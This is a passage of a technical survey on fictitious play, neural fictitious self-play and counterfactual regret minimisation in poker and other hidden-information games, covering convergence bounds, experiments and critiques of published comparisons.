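| Optimistic | $1/t$ with two actions each | one best response per player |
| Anticipatory | $t^{-1/(2n-2)}$, and $1/t$ in special games | two best responses per player |
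| Almost greedy | $1/(\kappa t)$, with $\kappa$ not bounded | the duality gap for many trial steps |

Hedge can require a lot of work per round even when it needs relatively few rounds. A player who faces 30 yes-or-no decisions has $2^{30}$ strategies, or about a billion. Two such players are guaranteed to reach a gap of 0.1 within about 16,600 rounds, but each has to update a billion weights in every round. Follow-the-perturbed-leader has the same problem if each strategy needs its own random number. But it can work with a best-response oracle if the noise can be added to a smaller set of payoffs from which the oracle computes its answer.

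For each trial step, the almost greedy rule needs only the best payoff each player could get against the new averages, but finding these payoffs takes two more best responses. With $\delta = 10^{-8}$, the search halves the interval about 28 times, which adds about 56 best responses to every round. If the oracle is a learning algorithm, each best response is a separate training run, and a poorly trained one makes the gap look smaller than it is, so the search may choose the wrong step.

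Optimistic and anticipatory play suit a learned oracle much better, because they change only the mixture of past opponents that a new response trains against. In optimistic play, the latest opponent appears twice as often as each earlier one. Cloud and colleagues tried anticipatory play with neural networks, training 11 policies in sequence. Each policy trained against the odd-numbered earlier policies and the most recent one, whereas in the ordinary version it trained against all earlier policies equally.

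They ran each version ten times on two games, with each run taking about five days, and measured the last policy's average return against its predecessors. This estimates one player's exploitability, which is half the duality gap in a symmetric game. In a simple fighting game with a maximum return of 20, the anticipatory version scored 7.4 and the ordinary one 10.6. In a grid-world version of rock-paper-scissors there was no real difference. Eleven policies are very few for such a test, since the anticipatory rule needed about 130 best responses to be consistently ahead on random matrices.

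## Fictitious play in games with many moves and hidden information

Poker players bet several times in a hand without seeing each other's cards. Game theorists represent such a game as a tree. At each node a player acts or chance deals a card, and each leaf gives the payoffs. Because some cards are hidden, a player often can't tell which node the game has reached. The nodes that a player can't tell apart when it is their turn form one information state, which represents everything the player knows at that point. A behavioural strategy gives a probability to each available action at every information state.

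Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, adapted fictitious play to games with many moves and hidden information. They tested it on games including River poker, the last betting round of limit Texas Hold'em, with the five shared cards already on the table and at most one raise. River poker has about 10 million states but only about 4,000 information states, because a state includes both players' cards and an information state includes only one player's. Each player's behavioural strategy therefore covers about 2,000 small decisions.

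### From a tree to a matrix

The convergence results for fictitious play all apply to games written as a payoff matrix. A game tree can be converted to a matrix with one row or column for each pure strategy, a complete plan that fixes one action at each of a player's information states. The number of plans is the product of the numbers of actions available at each state, so a player with ten yes-or-no decisions has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ plans. With two actions at each of 2,000 information states, as in River poker, the number is $2^{2000}$, or about $10^{602}$.

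This makes Robinson's bound useless, because its exponent is $1/(m+n-2)$ for a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. For two players with ten yes-or-no decisions each, the exponent is 1/2,046, so a gap of 0.1 would take $10^{2046}$ rounds even if we ignore the bound's constant factor. For River poker, the number of rounds would have about $2 \times 10^{602}$ digits. Some plans differ only in decisions that the player's own earlier moves rule out. Merging these plans shortens the list, but its length normally stays exponential.

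A program could avoid the matrix by storing only the best responses it has used, at most one per player per round. But the list would keep growing, and computing each new best response would involve the whole list. It would be better to merge each new best response into a single behavioural strategy, whose size stays the same.

### Averaging two strategies

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes the average in fictitious play as picking one of the past best responses at random before each game and following it to the end. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can replace any mixture of plans, including this one, with a behavioural strategy that reaches every state of the game with the same probability as the mixture, whatever the opponent does. Perfect recall means that each information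 state includes everything the player knew and did earlier in the game. Two strategies that reach every state with the same probability in this way are called realization-equivalent.

A player who forgets earlier moves can't always replace a mixed strategy with an equivalent behavioural strategy. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice and, at the second choice, no longer remembers the first. A mixture of "left both times" and "right both times" never produces left followed by right. To produce both of those sequences, a behavioural strategy must give both actions positive probability at each choice, so it will sometimes produce left followed by right as well.

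To find the equivalent behavioural strategy, let $x_\pi(s)$ be the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to the player's own earlier actions on the way to information state $s$. If the player uses $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda_1$ and $\pi_2$ with probability $\lambda_2$, the mixture plays action $a$ at $s$ with probability

$$\sigma(s,a) = \frac{w_1\,\pi_1(s,a) + w_2\,\pi_2(s,a)}{w_1 + w_2}, \qquad \text{where } w_k = \lambda_k\, x_{\pi_k}(s) .$$

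Each strategy's weight at $s$ is proportional to how often it leads to $s$. Chance and the opponent's moves also affect how often play reaches $s$, but they affect both strategies equally, so their effects cancel.

For example, suppose one strategy reaches a certain information state with probability 1 and plays $a$ there with probability 0.2, while another reaches it with probability 0.1 and always plays $a$. A player uses each strategy in 500 of 1,000 games. Ignoring chance and the opponent's moves, the first strategy reaches the state 500 times and plays $a$ 100 times, while the second reaches it 50 times and plays $a$ 50 times. The player therefore chooses $a$ in 150 of the 550 games that reach the state, a probability of 0.27. Averaging the two strategies' probabilities of playing $a$ would give 0.6, which is wrong because it gives both strategies equal weight even though the second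 seldom reaches the state.

### Full-width extensive-form fictitious play

Heinrich and colleagues used this formula to run fictitious play directly on the tree. Their full-width extensive-form fictitious play, or XFP, starts from arbitrary average strategies, such as uniformly random ones, and repeats two steps:

1. For each player, compute a best response to the opponent's average strategy by working from the leaves of the tree back to the root. At each information state, weight each node by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there, and pick the action with the highest expected payoff.
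2. Merge the best response $\beta$ into the average strategy $\pi$ at every information state $s$, using the update

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(s) = \pi(s) + \frac{\alpha\, x_\beta(s)}{(1-\alpha)\,x_\pi(s) + \alpha\, x_\beta(s)}\,\big(\beta(s) - \pi(s)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $1/t$ in ordinary fictitious play.

The update is the averaging formula with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. It can change the average strategy a lot at states the player has rarely reached. Suppose $\alpha = 1/10$, the average strategy reaches $s$ with probability 0.1, and the new best response always reaches $s$. The strategy at $s$ then moves 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, of the way towards the best response. At a state that the best response avoids, the average doesn't change, so the program can skip that part of the tree.

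The first step takes time proportional to the number of states, and the second to the number of information states. One iteration on River poker therefore covers about 10 million states, which is easy for a computer, but a matrix with $10^{602}$ rows would be impossible to write down.

However, XFP doesn't reduce the number of iterations. It is realization-equivalent to fictitious play on the matrix, so it produces the same sequence of gaps, given the same start and the same choice of best responses. Robinson's guarantee that the gap goes to zero therefore also applies to XFP. Any matrix game can be written as a tree in which the second player moves without seeing the first player's choice, so the slow games of Abernethy and colleagues are also slow for XFP, and no single polynomial rate holds for every game tree.

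The update weights also matter in practice. In 1996, Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth proposed a simpler rule that moves the strategy at every information state by $1/(t+1)$, however often the player reaches that state. According to Heinrich and colleagues, this rule isn't guaranteed to converge when information is hidden. They compared it with XFP on Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, two betting rounds and at most two raises per round. They ran each rule five times for 400,000 iterations from random starting strategies. The exploitability of the simpler rule stayed noisy, while every XFP run got much closer to equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver later reported, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), that XFP reached an exploitability of 0.06 on Leduc after about 1,000 iterations. They define exploitability as the average payoff of the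 two players' best responses, which is half the duality gap, so the gap was about 0.12.

Schulze (2023), in *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm*, returned to equal steps but changed the response. At each information state, the player takes the action that is best if their own later decisions stay as they are now. The strategy is then a count of how often each action has been best. Counting avoids the rounding errors that built up in Schulze's implementation of XFP, which sometimes made the measured exploitability negative until he rescaled the probabilities after every iteration.

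Schulze also offers a proof that this rule converges, but one step doesn't hold in general. Schulze tracks how much a player could gain by changing one decision at a time, averaged over the information states, and claims that this amount always shrinks in continuous time. A counterexample is a single player who can stop and receive 0.5, or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. If the player continues with probability 0.01 and would then choose the 1 with probability just over 0.5, the average gain is about 0.0025. By the time the second probability has risen to 0.75, continuing is clearly better than stopping, but the player still stops about half the time, and the average gain has grown to 0.125. The player does end up with the best plan here, so the rule may well converge, but this argument doesn't prove it.

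### Fictitious self-play

XFP visits every state in each iteration, including those that almost never occur, whereas Heinrich and colleagues' second method, fictitious self-play, uses only states that come up in simulated games. In each iteration of fictitious self-play, the players first play games against each other, using a mixture of their average strategies and their latest best responses. Each player then learns an approximate best response by reinforcement learning (trial and error from rewards). Finally, each player learns an approximate average strategy by supervised learning, which here means predicting the player's own past actions.

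Reinforcement learning can replace the exact best-response computation because, when the opponent's strategy is fixed, each player faces a single-agent decision problem (a Markov decision process). The opponent's moves are random events with fixed probabilities, like the deal of the cards, and the player's information states are the situations in which the player must choose an action. Any algorithm for such problems can therefore be used to search for a best response.

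Supervised learning on complete games can replace the exact average. If a program draws equally many games from each past best response, those that rarely reach an information state contribute few examples there, so each response gets the right weight. In the example above, the records would contain the state 550 times and action $a$ 150 times, so a learner that counted actions would get 0.27 without calculating any reach probabilities.

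Each iteration creates a new decision problem, but the learner doesn't have to start from scratch. Suppose the last best response fell short of the best possible payoff by $\varepsilon$, and the opponent's average then moved by a step of $\alpha$. Against the old part of the average the shortfall is still at most $\varepsilon$, and against the new part it is at most the payoff range $R$. The old response therefore falls short by at most

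$$(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon + \alpha R .$$

With payoffs between −1 and 1 and $\alpha = 1/1000$, one iteration adds at most 0.002 to the shortfall. For the learner's responses to improve steadily, learning has to reduce the shortfall by more than this in every iteration. Because $\alpha$ shrinks, a fixed amount of learning per iteration might be enough, but Heinrich and colleagues left open whether that can guarantee convergence.

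### How much error fictitious play tolerates

Robinson's theorem requires exact best responses and exact averages, so it doesn't cover fictitious self-play. Leslie and Collins (2006), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, proved a theorem that allows for errors in both. Their process updates the players' average strategies $\sigma_n$ by

$$\sigma_{n+1} = (1-\alpha_{n+1})\,\sigma_n + \alpha_{n+1}\,(b_n + M_{n+1}),$$

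where each player's part of $b_n$ earns within $\varepsilon_n$ of the best possible payoff against the opponent's average, and $M_{n+1}$ is a disturbance. In a two-player zero-sum game, the averages approach the set of equilibria under three conditions.

- The best-response error $\varepsilon_n$ goes to zero.
- The step sizes $\alpha_n$ go to zero, but their sum is infinite.
- Over any stretch of rounds whose steps add up to a fixed amount, the step-weighted sum of the disturbances goes to zero.

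The step sizes must have an infinite sum, because otherwise the averages could stop moving before they reached an equilibrium. They must also shrink, or each new response would keep moving the averages. The usual $1/n$ meets both requirements, and so does $1/\sqrt n$, which puts more weight on recent play. The condition on the disturbances allows random errors that cancel out over time but rules out a persistent bias.

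Leslie and Collins's proof compares the learning process with continuous-time fictitious play, as Hofbauer and Sorin's does for the exact rule. It allows the best-response error to shrink at any speed, whereas an earlier theorem by van der Genugten allowed only particular sequences of errors, with steps of $1/n$.

Because the theorem is so general, it gives no convergence rate. For instance, it covers a learner whose error in round $n$ is $1/\ln n$, which is still above 0.01 after $10^{43}$ rounds. It also does not give a gap for a run that stops after a fixed number of rounds, or for a learner whose error stops improving at some positive level.

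The condition on the disturbances is also stricter than it may look when a program learns the average strategy. Since the update multiplies the disturbance by $\alpha = 1/(n+1)$, an error of $\delta$ in the learned average counts as a disturbance of $(n+1)\,\delta$. If each iteration builds on the last and the errors all point the same way, the errors must shrink faster than $1/n$. Heinrich and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their experiments by counting actions in a table, which a program can update exactly. However, a neural network that must generalise between states can't rely on such a table.

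### The 2015 experiments

Heinrich and colleagues gave XFP and fictitious self-play 300 seconds each on several poker games and measured the exploitability of the average strategies. They defined exploitability as the sum of what the two best responses earn, which is the full duality gap. The reinforcement learner was fitted Q-iteration, which estimates the value of each action from a memory of past games, with room for 40,000 games per player. Once the memory was full, each iteration added only three new games per player, and the learner replayed 30 old ones.

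XFP was clearly better than fictitious self-play on six-card Leduc but learned more slowly on a 60-card version. A state includes both players' cards, so the number of states grows with the square of the number of cards, while the number of information states grows only linearly.

The difference was larger in River poker with a pot of 6. In one version, a professional-level player supplied realistic beliefs about which cards each side was likely to hold after the earlier betting. Fictitious self-play had an exploitability of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while XFP was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. In another version, all hands were equally likely. XFP did about equally well in both versions because it visits every state, however unlikely. Fictitious self-play ended with an exploitability more than 40% lower with realistic beliefs, because it could concentrate on the likely hands.

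These comparisons measure computing time, so they don't show how the gap depends on the number of iterations. Each iteration of XFP computes an exact best response, while each iteration of fictitious self-play adds only a little learning. Heinrich and colleagues counted ten iterations of fictitious self-play as one formal round of fictitious play when setting the mixture of strategies. They also tuned the learner by hand on six-card Leduc and used the same settings in every game, so better settings might exist for the larger games.

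### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the main alternative for these games, has a proven convergence rate. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced it in 2007. At each information state, CFR records each action's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned on average by always taking that action there. It weights each round by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to that state if the player tried to reach it. In the next round, the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, their probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. At the end, CFR averages the strategies with the same reach weights as XFP.

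Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information states. This gives an average regret of at most

$$\frac{\Delta\,|I|\,\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

after $T$ rounds, where $\Delta$ is the payoff range, $|I|$ is the number of the player's information states and $|A|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. The duality gap is the sum of the two players' average regrets, so it also falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. The size of the tree affects only the constant, and the constant grows in proportion to the number of information states instead of exponentially.

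The table compares the guarantees for a game the size of River poker, with 2,000 two-way decisions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. It includes Hedge, the softened rule that gives each plan a weight based on its past score.

| Method | Rounds that guarantee a gap of 0.1 | What it stores per player |
|---|---|---|
| XFP | $10^{2 \times 10^{602}}$, ignoring the constant | probabilities at 2,000 information states |
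| Hedge over complete plans | 1.1 million | $10^{602}$ weights |
| CFR | 13 billion | regrets and averages at 2,000 information states |

When Heinrich and colleagues published XFP in 2015, they could still point out that Karlin's conjecture would give fictitious play a convergence rate of the same order as CFR's. Wang's 2025 counterexample showed that this rate does not hold for games in general.

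The guarantee for CFR is very loose. Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on a simplified version of limit Texas Hold'em with about $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ states and 57 million information states, using a variant that samples the cards and so visits only 18,496 states per iteration. After 2 billion iterations, which took just under 14 days on four processors, a worst-case opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand within the simplified game, compared with 750 thousandths against a player who always folds. For a game of this size and this many iterations, the general bound allows an average regret of more than a thousand times the payoff range, so it doesn't restrict the regret at all. Zinkevich and colleagues mention a tighter bound specific to poker. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2018) also observe in *Lazy-CFR* that the measured regret of CFR is much lower than the 2007 bound.

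Direct comparisons are less one-sided than the theory. Schulze ran basic CFR, XFP and his own rule on a simplified poker game with 100 possible hands, one bet and one raise. All three had similar exploitability, which fell at a similar rate, and needed similar computation per iteration. However, Schulze plotted only one run per method on this one game, and Rudolph and colleagues state that CFR generally converges faster than fictitious play. Newer variants of CFR also have better guarantees. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves that with suitable rules at the information states, total regret stays below a constant, which gives the average strategies a gap of order $1/T$.

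Fictitious play is easier to combine with reinforcement learning than CFR is, because any algorithm that can learn a good reply to a fixed opponent can serve as its oracle. CFR needs a regret estimate for each action at each information state. According to Rudolph and colleagues, the most direct way to estimate these regrets from sampled games requires reweighting whole games by how likely they were, which makes the estimates very noisy in games with many moves and hard for a neural network to learn from.

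## Neural fictitious self-play and its measured exploitability

The 2015 version of fictitious self-play kept each player's average strategy in a table with an entry for every information state. A game like full limit Texas Hold'em has far too many information states for that. In 2016, Heinrich and Silver introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which replaced the table with a neural network and trained a second network to find best responses. Training a network on one information state also changes the strategy at similar states, including states that never came up in training.

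### Two networks and two memories

Each NFSP player has an action-value network and an average-policy network, and trains both while it plays against the other player.

The action-value network provides the best response. Its output $Q(s,a)$ estimates the payoff from taking action $a$ at information state $s$ and then playing as well as possible for the rest of the game. The best-response strategy $\beta$ takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. If action $a$ earned a reward $r$ and led to the player's next information state $s'$, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

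$$r + \max_{a'} Q'(s',a'),$$

where $Q'$ is an older copy of the network. The program refreshes this copy only now and then, so that the target doesn't shift with every update. This is deep Q-learning, also known as DQN, which Silver and other researchers had already used to play Atari games. It replaces the exact best-response calculation of XFP, which covers every state, with estimates from sampled steps.

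The sampled steps come from a circular buffer, a memory that overwrites its oldest entries. For Leduc Hold'em, the six-card poker game, it held 200,000 steps. The buffer discards old games because the player needs a best response to the opponent's current average strategy, and in old games the opponent was using an earlier one. It doesn't matter which of its own strategies the player was following, because the formula uses the best next action rather than the one the player took.

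The average-policy network $\Pi$ replaces the exact averaging step. It learns to predict the actions of the player's own past best responses by minimising the average of $-\log \Pi(s,a)$ over a memory of those actions. A sufficiently flexible network minimises this loss when its probabilities match the action frequencies in the memory at each information state. If 300 of the 1,000 actions stored for some information state are raises, the network should raise there with probability 0.3.

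Fictitious play gives every past round the same weight, so this memory must not over-represent recent games. Heinrich and Silver therefore used a reservoir, which held two million decisions in Leduc. Once the reservoir is full, the $n$th decision enters with probability $2{,}000{,}000/n$ and replaces a random entry. After 20 million decisions, each has the same 10% chance of being in the memory. A circular buffer of the same size would hold only the most recent two million.

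### Why the players mix their strategies

The best-response network must train on games in which the opponent plays its average strategy. But the average-strategy network learns from a reservoir that records only decisions the player made while following its best response. If both players always played their average strategies, the reservoirs would stay empty.

NFSP players therefore choose a strategy at random before each game and keep it until the game ends. With probability $\eta$ they use the best response, and otherwise the average strategy. Heinrich and Silver set $\eta$, the anticipatory parameter, to 0.1. From the opponent's point of view, the player's strategy is then

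$$\sigma = (1-\eta)\,\pi + \eta\,\beta = \pi + \eta\,(\beta - \pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the average strategy. Since $\beta - \pi$ is the direction in which fictitious play moves the average next, the opponent is learning a response to a short-term forecast. Heinrich and Silver took this idea from work by Shamma and Arslan on fictitious play in continuous time, which showed that the right amount of anticipation can make play more stable near an equilibrium. Optimistic and anticipatory fictitious play work in a similar way, but there the weight on the forecast shrinks as the number of rounds grows. In NFSP it stays at one tenth.

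A best response to $\sigma$ can earn up to $\eta R/(1-\eta)$ less against $\pi$ than the best response to $\pi$ does, where $R$ is the payoff range. With $\eta = 0.1$ and payoffs between −1 and 1, this bound is 0.22. The shortfall does no harm in rock-paper-scissors, because once the average payoffs of the three actions are within a tenth of each other, the forecast determines the next action, so the players cycle through rock, paper and scissors and the averages even out. But Leslie and Collins's theorem requires the shortfall to vanish, and a fixed $\eta$ doesn't guarantee this even if both networks learn perfectly.

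### The poker results of 2016

For Leduc, Heinrich and Silver tuned NFSP by hand on a network with a single hidden layer of 64 units, then tried other sizes with the same settings. Larger networks reached lower exploitability. NFSP got down to 0.06, the level that XFP reaches after about 1,000 iterations. (This is a duality gap of 0.12 by the paper's definition of exploitability, although another sentence in the paper fits a gap of 0.06 better.)

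Heinrich and Silver then changed one part of NFSP at a time. When they replaced the reservoir with a sliding window, NFSP diverged. A window discards old responses at a constant rate, so the steps in the average never shrink. With $\eta = 0.5$, exploitability stopped improving early, and they suspect that so much anticipation violates Shamma and Arslan's stability conditions. A reservoir that gave somewhat more weight to recent decisions still worked, but the results were noisy.

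Heinrich and Silver set $\eta = 1$ to test whether the average strategy was needed during play. Both players then always use their best response, which makes them ordinary DQN learners. The average-policy network still records their behaviour but doesn't affect it. Heinrich and Silver tried twelve combinations of learning rate, exploration and memory type and kept the best. DQN's final strategy was highly exploitable, as expected of a deterministic strategy in poker. Its average strategy didn't approach an equilibrium either.

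That second failure is harder to explain, because a DQN player with a long memory also learns a response to the opponent's past play. Heinrich and Silver attribute it to the training data. Two players who always follow their latest best responses encounter only a narrow range of situations, and that range shifts abruptly whenever a response changes. Under NFSP, players use their average strategies in nine games out of ten, and these strategies change more and more slowly.

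In limit Texas Hold'em, NFSP played against the top three programs of the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The results are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, with standard errors.

| Opponent | NFSP's result per hand |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale, and expert humans win about 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games. The loss to Hyperborean is 1.5 standard errors from zero, so NFSP may have been equally strong. NFSP learned from the raw cards and betting history, whereas the leading programs relied on expert knowledge of which hands to treat alike.

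These matches don't measure exploitability, though. None of the three programs searched for weaknesses in NFSP, and a strategy can do well against all of them and still lose heavily to a best response. The strategy in the table also always takes the average-policy network's most probable action, whereas fictitious play is supposed to produce the average strategy itself. During training, the strategy that takes the most probable action lost about 20 per hand to SmooCT, and the average strategy lost about 50.

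### Errors that no theorem controls

Robinson's convergence guarantee applies to NFSP only if its networks match the exact method. They differ from it in several ways, and nobody has proved how much the resulting errors add to exploitability.

Neural fictitious self-play never fully computes a best response. In Leduc, each network made two updates with 128 samples each for every 128 steps of play, so the program used each step about twice before the buffer discarded it. The opponent's average strategy also kept changing during training. Even with unlimited time, deep Q-learning has no general guarantee of finding a best response.

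The $1/t$ rate in continuous time depends on a cancellation that requires both players' responses to be exactly optimal. A response that is almost optimal against the opponent's average strategy can be much worse against the opponent's latest response, and the difference can add to the gap. This also happens in ordinary fictitious play when a player keeps an action one round too long, but a network may need thousands of games to reverse its ranking of two actions.

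The average is also imperfect. Leduc has 936 information states, so a reservoir of two million decisions holds more than 2,000 for each on average. But in a large game, most information states never appear in the reservoir, and the strategy there depends on how the network generalises. Such errors tend to be in the same direction from round to round, which violates the conditions of Leslie and Collins's theorem.

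Finally, the distribution of NFSP's data drifts as the opponent changes. XFP can ignore the opponent's moves when it averages two strategies, because both face the same opponent. Suppose an NFSP player uses one response for 1,000 games while the opponent bets half the time, then another for 1,000 games while the opponent bets a tenth of the time. For decisions after a bet, the reservoir then contains 500 from the first response and 100 from the second, so the network gives the first a weight of 5/6. The exact average would give it 1/2.

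Heinrich and Silver studied some of these effects by adding errors to XFP. In one test, the best-response calculation sometimes returned the value of a random action instead of the best one. Exploitability was higher with more noise, but it kept falling at every noise level. In another test, they replaced the shrinking step size $1/t$ with a constant. Smaller constants slowed progress at first but gave better results later, and exploitability levelled off instead of diverging. With a step size of 1, each player responds only to the opponent's latest strategy, and XFP failed to converge. These tests suggest that fictitious play copes well with moderate errors. But they don't include the drift in the data, and random noise is easier to average out than a mistake that a network repeats at many similar states.

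The Hold'em experiment used a nearly constant step size. Its reservoir held 30 million decisions and accepted each new one with a probability of at least 0.25, so in the long run old decisions were gradually replaced over about 120 million new ones.

### Later variants

Several groups have tried to improve NFSP by replacing its DQN learner. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a tree search that simulates possible continuations before each move. On a four-by-four Othello board, this version converged, while NFSP's exploitability oscillated. The paper also presents a version that keeps DQN but collects games in four parallel threads. After two hours of training on a simplified Leduc game, it had an exploitability of about 0.64, compared with 0.75 for ordinary NFSP. Both are more than ten times the 0.06 that Heinrich and Silver reported, so although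 the games differ, the NFSP baseline was probably far from its best.

The same paper shows that learning adds many iterations in very small games. In Matching Pennies, exact fictitious play converged within 200 iterations, while NFSP took more than 3,000. In rock-paper-scissors, NFSP took more than 10,000.

In *Optimize Neural Fictitious Self-Play in Regret Minimization Thinking*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced DQN with a learner based on regret matching, the rule that CFR applies at each information state. They argue that the error in the best response then shrinks in every round, whereas in NFSP it may rise and fall. But the theorem they rely on shows only that regret goes to zero eventually, and it assumes exact regrets instead of a network's estimates.

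Their method reached lower exploitability than NFSP in Leduc, Liar's Dice and tic-tac-toe. In tic-tac-toe matches against NFSP, it won 67.4% of games even when NFSP moved first. The first player can always get at least a draw, so this NFSP player had learned the game badly, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from regret matching and how much from a weak opponent.

### The comparison by Rudolph and colleagues

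Most studies of deep learning for such games measured exploitability only in games about as small as Leduc. For larger games, researchers usually reported matches between programs, which can mislead because one program can beat another without being less exploitable, as rock beats scissors. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in much larger games within about 90 seconds, and used it to test whether NFSP and similar methods perform well enough to justify their complexity.

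They compared seven algorithms. Three are generic policy-gradient methods, which play games with the current strategy and raise the probability of actions that turned out well. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best known, and the other two are phasic policy gradient (PPG) and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). MMD's update shows what they have in common:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}\, q(A) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

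Here $q(A)$ is the value of action $A$, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term rewards good actions. If the reference strategy $\rho$ is uniformly random, the second term keeps the player randomising. The third keeps each update small. PPO and PPG have an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, and their own ways of limiting the update. All three methods use the latest strategy as the result, so they don't need an average-policy network.

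The other four algorithms were NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD. PSRO (Policy Space Response Oracles) trains a new best response in each round against an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones. ESCHER is a deep learning version of CFR. R-NaD adds a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy and periodically updates that reference.

The paper's main text covers four games, the classical and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Hex, all played without seeing the opponent's pieces. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. A player who picks an occupied cell tries again in the classical version and loses the turn in the abrupt version. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states and between 19 and 29 billion states in total.

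For each game and algorithm, Rudolph and colleagues drew 50 random settings and trained each three times for 10 million steps. They then trained the five best settings ten more times with fresh random seeds, so that a lucky run during tuning couldn't decide the result. The 5,600 runs on the four games took more than 278,000 CPU hours. The paper's appendices refer to a fifth game and 7,000 runs.

In these runs, none of the four more specialised algorithms outperformed the policy-gradient methods. NFSP approached or matched them in a few cases but usually had higher exploitability, and it did poorly in direct matches. The paper reports NFSP's exploitability only as box plots. Only a tenth of PSRO's settings had exploitability below a threshold that ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 depending on the game, where 1 is the worst possible. Giving each best response about 20 times as many training games made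 PSRO worse, presumably because fewer rounds then fitted into the budget.

The policy-gradient methods did best with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, while the default for PPO in seven common software libraries is between 0 and 0.01. Earlier studies that found PPO highly exploitable may have used too little randomisation.

The paper also reports results for exact methods that store the whole strategy in a table, without neural networks. These results suggest roughly how well NFSP could have done with perfect learning. The results table shows exploitability after 512 iterations.

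| Game | Information states | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 0.0000002 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

(The paper halves the duality gap when it defines exploitability but not in the formula for its software, so the gap in abrupt Dark Hex could be either 0.19 or 0.39. This doesn't affect comparisons within the table.)

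Dark Hex is easy for every method because the first player can force a win without randomising. In the other three games, exact fictitious play was 6 to 18 times as exploitable as basic CFR. In abrupt Dark Hex, if its exploitability falls like $t^{-1/2}$ from there, fictitious play would need about 22,000 iterations to match what basic CFR achieved after 512, and about 19 million to match discounted CFR, a newer version that gives less weight to early iterations.

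Rudolph and colleagues report that MMD had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex after 10 million steps of sampled play. They estimated these values by training opponents against MMD, so the true values may be higher. Still, they are close to what fictitious play achieved with 512 exact best responses and exact averages. Better networks would therefore not have made NFSP clearly better than MMD unless it could also complete many more rounds.

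### How fair was the comparison?

Rudolph and colleagues had predicted that NFSP would lose, and they say readers should look closely at how they tuned it. Several details may have put NFSP at a disadvantage.

The search for NFSP's learning rate may have missed the best values. It covered 0.00125 to 0.08, and the default of 0.01 came from an example for Leduc poker. All algorithms used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update so that its size depends mainly on the learning rate. Heinrich and Silver had used plain gradient descent, and learning rates that suit plain gradient descent are often too large for Adam. PPO's default was lower, at 0.00025. By contrast, the entropy coefficient for the policy-gradient methods started at 0.05, a value taken from earlier work on MMD that had used two of the same games.

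The budget was also short for a method that averages over its whole history. With $\eta = 0.1$, 10 million steps add about one million decisions to the reservoirs, which is less than 4% of the number of information states in abrupt Dark Hex. NFSP also split these decisions between separate networks for the two players, while PPO trained one network on both sides of the game. A reservoir with the default capacity of two million would never have filled, so the final average still included the first, almost random, best responses. By comparison, the Leduc example trains for 20 million games, although Leduc has only 936 information states.

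The paper lists further limitations. All the games hide moves rather than cards, involve no chance, give rewards only at the end and use a three-by-three board. The study included only one algorithm from each family, although dozens of variants exist. In preliminary experiments, every algorithm kept improving after 10 million steps. Rudolph and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that policy-gradient methods are at least as good as the alternatives, but their results show that these methods are a strong baseline, which few earlier studies had tuned properly.

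### Newer comparisons

A different group, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), has since reached similar results on a wider range of games. Their paper, *NashPG*, introduced a policy-gradient method that penalises distance from a reference strategy and regularly resets the reference to the current strategy. They compared it with NFSP, PSRO, R-NaD and MMD on seven games, including Leduc, Liar's Dice, Battleship and no-limit Texas Hold'em. NFSP and PSRO used PPO instead of DQN to learn their best responses, and all methods shared the same network designs.

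NFSP and PSRO often converged more slowly than the new method, NashPG, and in some games they ended with higher exploitability. In direct matches against NFSP, NashPG won an average of 0.119 per game in Liar's Dice, 0.163 in no-limit Hold'em and 0.174 in Battleship. Against MMD, it had a clear advantage only in Hold'em. The results in Liar's Dice and Battleship were too close to zero to show which of the two methods was better.

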